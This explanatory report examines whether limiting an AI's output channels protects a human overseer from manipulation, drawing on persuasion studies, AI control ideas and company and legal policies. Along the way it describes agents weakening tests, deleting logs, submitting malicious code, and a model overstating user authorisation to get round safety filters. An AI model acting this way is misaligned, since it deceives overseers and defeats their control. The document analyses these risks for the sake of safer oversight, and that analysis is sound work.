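The brief AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, and its effect did not detectably weaken. The experiment could have missed modest differences, but the plausible range for the brief AI runs from 1.5 points weaker than the ordinary one to 6.9 points stronger. That range excludes a 30% reduction, which Hackenburg and colleagues measured when they limited length and speed, and which would have been 3.3 points here. Removing the facts cut the effect by about two-thirds.

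The two results may differ because one AI kept more of its factual claims than the other. The brief AI halved its words but kept about two-thirds of its claims, while Hackenburg and colleagues' restricted AI kept only a third. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and subjects, but it suggests that a mild limit mostly removes padding, so the overseer loses little useful information but gains little protection. A limit tight enough to weaken the AI also removes facts that she could have checked.

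An overseer loses less from a restricted channel if she can get the facts elsewhere. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had 1,147 British people research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Research widened the gap between people's agreement with true statements and their agreement with false ones by about 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot's estimated advantage over search was only 0.02 points, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The chatbot's main benefit was speed, with its users taking about 18 minutes and search users about 20. People who used a chatbot instructed to persuade ended up about as well informed as those who used an ordinary one.

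When the information is public, an overseer who can't converse with an AI can use a search engine instead and may lose only a couple of minutes. But a search engine can't explain a change that the hospital AI made to a program this morning. For that, she would have to rely on the program's documentation, its test results and the colleague who wrote the original version.

The trade-off may be worse for actions than for opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared eight strategies for getting people to sign a petition. Giving information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan how they would act and 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. If approving a change is more like signing a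 petition than like forming an opinion, a tight limit could remove the explanation but leave the pressure to approve, since a request such as "Please approve this before five o'clock" takes only six words.

### Restricting the kind of output

People often misjudge an AI's answer when they see only the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether the AI was right.

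| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. A one-sided argument led participants to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments for and against led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so this format is the most promising for an overseer. But each format had only 25 participants and about 200 judgements, so the differences between formats could easily be due to chance.

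The loss from giving only a bare answer also depended on the person. Participants who said they knew the solution judged 80% of bare answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who couldn't solve the problem. An overseer who could have written the change herself would lose far less from the approve-or-reject form than one who couldn't.

Other experiments also suggest that explanations often make people agree with an AI without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The format changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. An earlier experiment, summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found that explanations made people rely more on answers whether they were right or wrong. An overseer who gives up the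 AI's explanations may therefore lose less than she thinks.

An overseer would lose more if she gave up the AI's evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied human raters doing an important oversight job, checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were true. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers varied which parts of its work the raters saw, and focused on 280 sentences where it had low confidence.

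When the AI's verdict on a sentence was right, unaided raters were correct 71.3% of the time, raters who saw only the search results and quotations 79.3%, and raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts 86%. When the AI's verdict was wrong, unaided raters were correct 61.5% of the time. Seeing only the search results and quotations did no detectable harm in those cases (64.0%), but raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided raters.

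The successful version restricted the kind of output, not its length. The AI could supply many quotations but no arguments, and software guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page. The hospital could similarly let the AI choose tests for the new program, then run them on the hospital's own computers and show the overseer the results. The AI couldn't invent a result, but it could avoid any test involving newborn twins. A hostile AI could also select real quotations that give a false impression, as with the physicians' citations.

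A short list of answers can also preserve some of an AI's usefulness. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong.

An overseer's experience changes how much usefulness is lost by restricting the channel. Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of raters after more practice and found that unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. A practised overseer might do better without the AI's opinion even when the AI is honest.

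### Output that a computer can check

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. At 40 characters a line, the proof is nearly 400,000 times as long as a 294-word message, so no low-bandwidth channel would have allowed it. But people can accept the result without being persuaded by the proof, as long as they trust the checking software and read the statement it checked, which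 is that every zero of a certain function, apart from the negative even numbers, has real part ½.

Restricting an AI to this kind of work is an older idea. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposed building reliable oracles for mathematics from existing computer algebra systems, which calculate answers such as the solution of an equation, and theorem provers, which confirm that a statement follows from a set of axioms. Checking a proof usually takes much less computing than finding one, so a simple checker can verify the proofs of a far more capable AI.

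Computer algebra is the weaker half of the proposal, because it can give wrong answers without warning. Sarma and Hay's examples include a standard formula for integration:

$$\int x^n \, dx = \frac{x^{n+1}}{n+1}$$

The formula $\int x^n\,dx = \frac{x^{n+1}}{n+1}$ fails when $n = -1$, because it divides by zero, and the correct answer is $\ln x$. An algebra system that applies the formula first and fills in $n$ afterwards will get this case wrong, and a hostile AI could exploit such errors. One remedy is to do the algebra inside a theorem prover, which has to prove each simplification. But existing algebra systems took hundreds of person-years to build, and someone would have to redo much of that work.

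Theorem provers can also check programs against a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. Sarma and Hay noted that companies rarely did this, and mainly for computer chips and critical software, because the proof was often harder to write than the program. AI that can write millions of lines of proof should greatly reduce this work, but people still have to decide what the program should do.

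For the migration, the hospital might require that no data disappear:

$$\forall r \in \text{Old} \;\; \exists s \in \text{New} : \; s \text{ contains all the data in } r$$

In words, for every old record $r$ there must be a new record $s$ that contains all of $r$'s data. The AI's change can satisfy this requirement, because a merged record contains the data of both twins. The checker would accept the proof, and the twins would still share a record. The hospital could also require that different old records go to different new ones, which would protect the twins but forbid the program from merging the 3,000 real duplicates. The hospital wants to merge two records exactly when they belong to the same person, but nothing in the records defines when they do.

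With a proof, the overseer therefore has to judge only one short statement instead of 200 lines of code. This makes her job much easier, especially if the hospital's own staff write the statement and several of them examine it. But she can't use a proof for most of her decisions, because no formal specification covers whether the nurses will cope with a new system or whether this is a sensible weekend to introduce it.

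### Actions don't need a persuasive message

All four channels depend on the AI having to ask before anything happens. Many current systems are *agents*, which edit files and run programs themselves. If the hospital AI can change the migration program directly, it doesn't have to persuade anyone to approve the change, so limiting its messages doesn't prevent the harm. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the model submitted malicious code before it put any pressure on the maintainer.

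An agent can also influence its overseer without writing to her. It could weaken the tests so that the new program passes and the hospital's own system gives her a reassuring result, or it could delete the log entry that would have made her suspicious. A rule about messages would have to cover every file she might read, including files that other people believe they control.

The hospital could go back to messages only by having the agent propose each action for her to approve. But if the agent took 300 actions a day and each needed two minutes of review, she would spend ten hours a day on approvals, and would soon be approving actions without looking. Researchers in the field of AI control study how to limit and monitor what an untrusted agent does, which is a different problem from limiting what it says.

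Narrow channels remain useful where the AI only advises, or where a person must approve an action. A hospital using an agent with broad permissions would gain more from limiting which files the agent can change than from narrowing its channel.

### Safeguards that leave the channel open

One way to reduce an AI's influence without removing any information is to tell people what it is trying to do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label stating that it was an AI made no meaningful difference. When participants also read its instructions, including the instruction to hide its persuasive goal, the shift fell by half, to 6.3 points. This was a larger reduction than Hackenburg and colleagues got from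 limiting length and speed.

When Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9. The difference could be chance, but the data also don't rule out that the warning halved the effect. The warning didn't include the AI's instructions, and seeing those may be what makes people suspicious. A hospital can quote the instructions it has given its AI, but not a goal that the AI picked up in training and conceals. A suspicious overseer may also discount true claims as readily as false ones, and measuring people's opinions on policy can't show whether this happens.

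Independent fact-checking deals with that problem more directly. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people working alone. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the researchers accepted the AI's confident verdicts and sent the other 15% of sentences to people, who saw the AI's quotations and decided by majority vote.

Those sentences were about facts that anyone could look up online. To check a claim about the hospital's backups, a fact-checker needs the logs directly from the backup system, not from the AI that made the claim. If the fact-checker is also an AI, it should be a different model, since two copies of one model may share errors or goals.

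Limits on session length look less promising, because an AI evidently doesn't need a long session to influence people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), chats lasted an average of 1.2 minutes. On the questions participants had been least sure about, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but only 47% of their answers were right afterwards. Costello and colleagues' second experiment replaced the conversation with a single message, which kept about 79% of the effect (plausible range 58% to 101%).

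The covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* failed even though participants had already used the chatbot for four weeks. A time limit could also do the most harm to reflective overseers, because *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that longer conversations with an AI increased knowledge mainly for reflective users. Sarma and Hay mention resetting the oracle after each question instead, so that it can't manipulate someone gradually over many answers. The overseer could then talk for as long as she liked, but she would have to explain the background every time.

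Several reviewers are usually better than one. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote among unaided raters, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority should be right about 90% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.75^k \, 0.25^{5-k} \approx 0.90$$

The researchers had between five and six ratings per sentence, so the smaller gain suggests that people tended to make the same mistakes. An AI that shows every reviewer the same misleading evidence would make their mistakes overlap even more. The hospital could reduce the overlap by having one reviewer work only from the code and another only from the test results. Using more reviewers takes more staff time. At the raters' average speed, one judgement took less than two and a half minutes, and five or six took about 13 minutes.

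The hospital could also separate the person who talks to the AI from the person who decides. An analyst would question the AI about the change for as long as necessary and write a report, and the overseer would decide from the report without communicating with the AI. The AI couldn't press the overseer for an immediate answer or adapt its replies to her doubts. But if the analyst believes a false claim, he will repeat it in the report, and a single message can have most of the persuasive effect of a conversation.

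No experiment appears to have tested this arrangement. It would probably work better if the analyst had to record how she checked each claim and include the best case against approval, much like the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study. The overseer could still ask follow-up questions through the analyst, so the main drawback would be delay.

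## Do AI companies and regulators restrict output channels to prevent manipulation?

If the hospital limited its AI to short text messages to protect the overseer's judgement, it would go further than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic do in their main safety policies. All three companies restrict what their models can do or send, but mostly to prevent impersonation, harmful actions or theft of the models. They address manipulation mainly through testing and monitoring.

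### Limits on voices

The clearest example of a product with a restricted output channel is GPT-4o, which OpenAI allows to speak only in preset voices. OpenAI adopted this rule because an AI that can copy anyone's voice could help people commit fraud or spread false information. A second program enforces the rule with little disruption, since only about 4% of its alarms in English were false. The rule doesn't limit how persuasive the approved voices can be.

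OpenAI also limits GPT-4o's speech for other reasons. It blocks music to protect copyright, and it told an early version of the voice mode not to sing. It blocks erotic and violent speech on the grounds that speech affects people more strongly than text, which is closer to the argument for a text-only rule. But the filter checks only the words of the user's request, not how the AI sounds.

Some of the outside testers OpenAI recruited worried that false information might be more persuasive when spoken, especially if someone told the model to sound emotional. OpenAI responded by measuring how persuasive the voice was, and rated the risk as low. Its policy at the time allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI had already released GPT-4o with text output, so a high score for voice could in principle have kept the model text-only.

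### How company safety frameworks treat persuasion

OpenAI dropped that check in April 2025. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, no longer includes persuasion. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and that it would instead rely on other measures, such as investigating misuse and banning the use of its products for political campaigning.

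OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer includes persuasion, even as a "research category", OpenAI's term for risks it studies but doesn't yet track for every release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Two of the research categories still cover part of what matters to an overseer. One is the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, including any "social engineering" they require, which means tricking people into giving access or information. The other is the ability and tendency to undermine safeguards, for instance through deception. The framework could therefore still apply to a model that manipulated OpenAI's own staff, but probably not to one that only swayed voters.

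Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. New Californian and European rules then led the company to address it again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets those rules. It covers "harmful manipulation", defined as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, such as through influence operations or election interference. OpenAI sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

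Monitoring is a reasonable way to catch an influence operation, which usually needs many messages and leaves evidence. It would protect the hospital overseer less, because a single mistaken approval could destroy patient records before anyone reviewed the conversation.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google classes this as a misuse risk, so the concern is people who use a model to manipulate others, not a model that manipulates its overseer. The framework's examples of safeguards against misuse include safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identities, but not limits on the length,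 speed or modality of a model's output.

Google told Axios that it tests manipulation on people (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes one such test, a study by Akbulut and colleagues that varied the model's instructions but not its output channel.

Anthropic covers harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy does not cover manipulation. The thresholds in that policy concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research.

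In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test as Anthropic first used it, describes simulated social media platforms where the model must deal with moderators and opponents. In one scenario, it must run a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range for the second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the model was persuading simulated people. The test is also weak evidence about overseers, because an overseer deals with one AI about one decision and may know the subject well.

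Of all these tests, only OpenAI's work on GPT-4o in 2024 measured text and voice separately, and it used different methods for the two.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* suggests, as one safeguard against a misaligned model, that the model "lacks access to output channels" through which it could do harm. OpenAI means measures such as cutting off internet access, withholding passwords and running the model in a *sandbox*, an isolated part of a computer system. However, a model confined in this way can still write anything to the person supervising it.

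OpenAI also lists human approval of an agent's actions as a safeguard, but this works only if the agent can't persuade the approver to allow actions they should reject. OpenAI proposes testing whether people with the relevant expertise reliably understand a monitoring system's warnings and act on them in time. This test would be close to the missing experiment on overseers if the agent could also argue against the warnings, using a different channel for each group of participants.

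### Caps on outgoing data

Companies do limit bandwidth to protect a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can detect and block unusually large flows of data. Anthropic described these controls as preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights unnoticed would be very hard. OpenAI also restricts outgoing traffic by default where its models run.

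The method works because weights are very large and text is small, as Rinberg and colleagues explain. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte ($10^{12}$ bytes) and the cap lets out ten gigabytes ($10^{10}$ bytes) a day. Stealing the weights would then take

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{10}} = 100 \text{ days}$$

A 294-word message is about 1,800 bytes, so the same cap would allow more than five million such messages a day. The company can slow down theft without its customers noticing the limit.

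This is Lampson's compromise of tolerating a slow leak, and it suits a harm that requires a lot of data. But a person can be misled with very little text. Liu and colleagues found that human persuaders lowered quiz takers' accuracy with an average of 14 words per question. A cap that protected an overseer would have to be millions of times tighter than one that protects model weights, and people would notice it in every conversation.

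### What the law restricts

Most of the relevant laws govern what an AI does to people or what a company must disclose, and leave the choice of output channels to the company.

| Rule | What it does | Does it restrict the channel? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Commits signatories to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation | No |
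| California's frontier AI law | Makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | Requires disclosure that a chatbot is artificial, and breaks for minors | Only by interrupting long sessions |
| US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | Requires consent before many automated calls | Yes, for phone calls |

The EU's ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble gives sounds, images and video that people can't consciously perceive as examples of subliminal techniques. These resemble the "hypnotic pattern" that early advocates of text-only boxes wanted to keep out. A text-only rule would be one way to comply, but a company may also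 use video without such techniques, and text can break the law too. If the hospital AI deceived the overseer into a decision that seriously harmed patients, the ban could apply whether the AI had spoken or written.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Psychological Manipulation and Harmful Content* compares this ban to a rule in Anthropic's usage policy against using Claude for psychological manipulation. Anthropic can suspend customers who break its rule. That may deter a person who wants to manipulate others, but it does nothing to stop a model that manipulates people on its own initiative.

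The EU code of practice is closer to the overseer's problem. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the same four in a template for company safety policies. The code's description of the risk covers attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, and specifically mentions multi-turn conversations. The code therefore treats interactivity as relevant to the risk, but it contains no instruction for companies to limit it.

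Independent experts wrote the code, and companies choose whether to sign it. By July 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had said they would sign it, according to MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Following the code helps a company demonstrate that it complies with the AI Act, but isn't conclusive proof.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it published its own. The law lets developers choose their safeguards, so a company could comply with a text-only rule or with none of the restrictions in the AI boxing literature.

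California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Disclosure may prevent some deception, but it is a weak defence against persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labelling a chatbot as an AI did not meaningfully change its influence.

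The one clear restriction on voice is a 2024 ruling by the US Federal Communications Commission that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an existing law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent first. The ruling protects people from unwanted calls and fraud. It wouldn't stop a hospital from giving an overseer a talking assistant that she had agreed to use.

### Products and internal models

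AI products have been moving away from narrow channels. GPT-4o accepts text, sound, images and video, and can answer with text, sound and images. It responds to speech in 0.32 seconds on average, which OpenAI presents as an advance because it is similar to human response time in conversation. The restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment took 92 seconds to respond, nearly 300 times as long.

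Claude produces only text, but people can listen to it because Anthropic offers a voice that reads the text aloud. Anthropic mentions the text-only output when describing the model's training and the voice when discussing how to mark AI-generated content. It does not present text as a safeguard against manipulation in either place. A text-only model is easy to connect to a voice or an animated face, so a company that wanted the protection of a text-only rule would have to apply it to the whole product.

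The most capable models also do much more than answer questions. Anthropic uses Claude Mythos Preview heavily as an agent, for coding and other work. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic considers the danger that an AI with broad access inside an organisation might manipulate the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. This is close to the hospital's problem, except that the AI could change the evidence before an overseer saw it.

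Neither OpenAI nor Google argues in its framework for or against restricting its most capable internal models to text. Their proposals for internal use focus on the models' actions. Google suggests limiting a model's access and monitoring its reasoning, and OpenAI suggests sandboxes and tamper-proof logs. One likely reason for this focus is that a model that could only send messages couldn't do most of the work these companies want from it.

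Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 suggests what such a model might do with a few words. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic found this and similar behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. A false claim of permission can be as short as "The user approved this." A length limit wouldn't stop a claim that short, but a system that checked its own records for the approval would block it.
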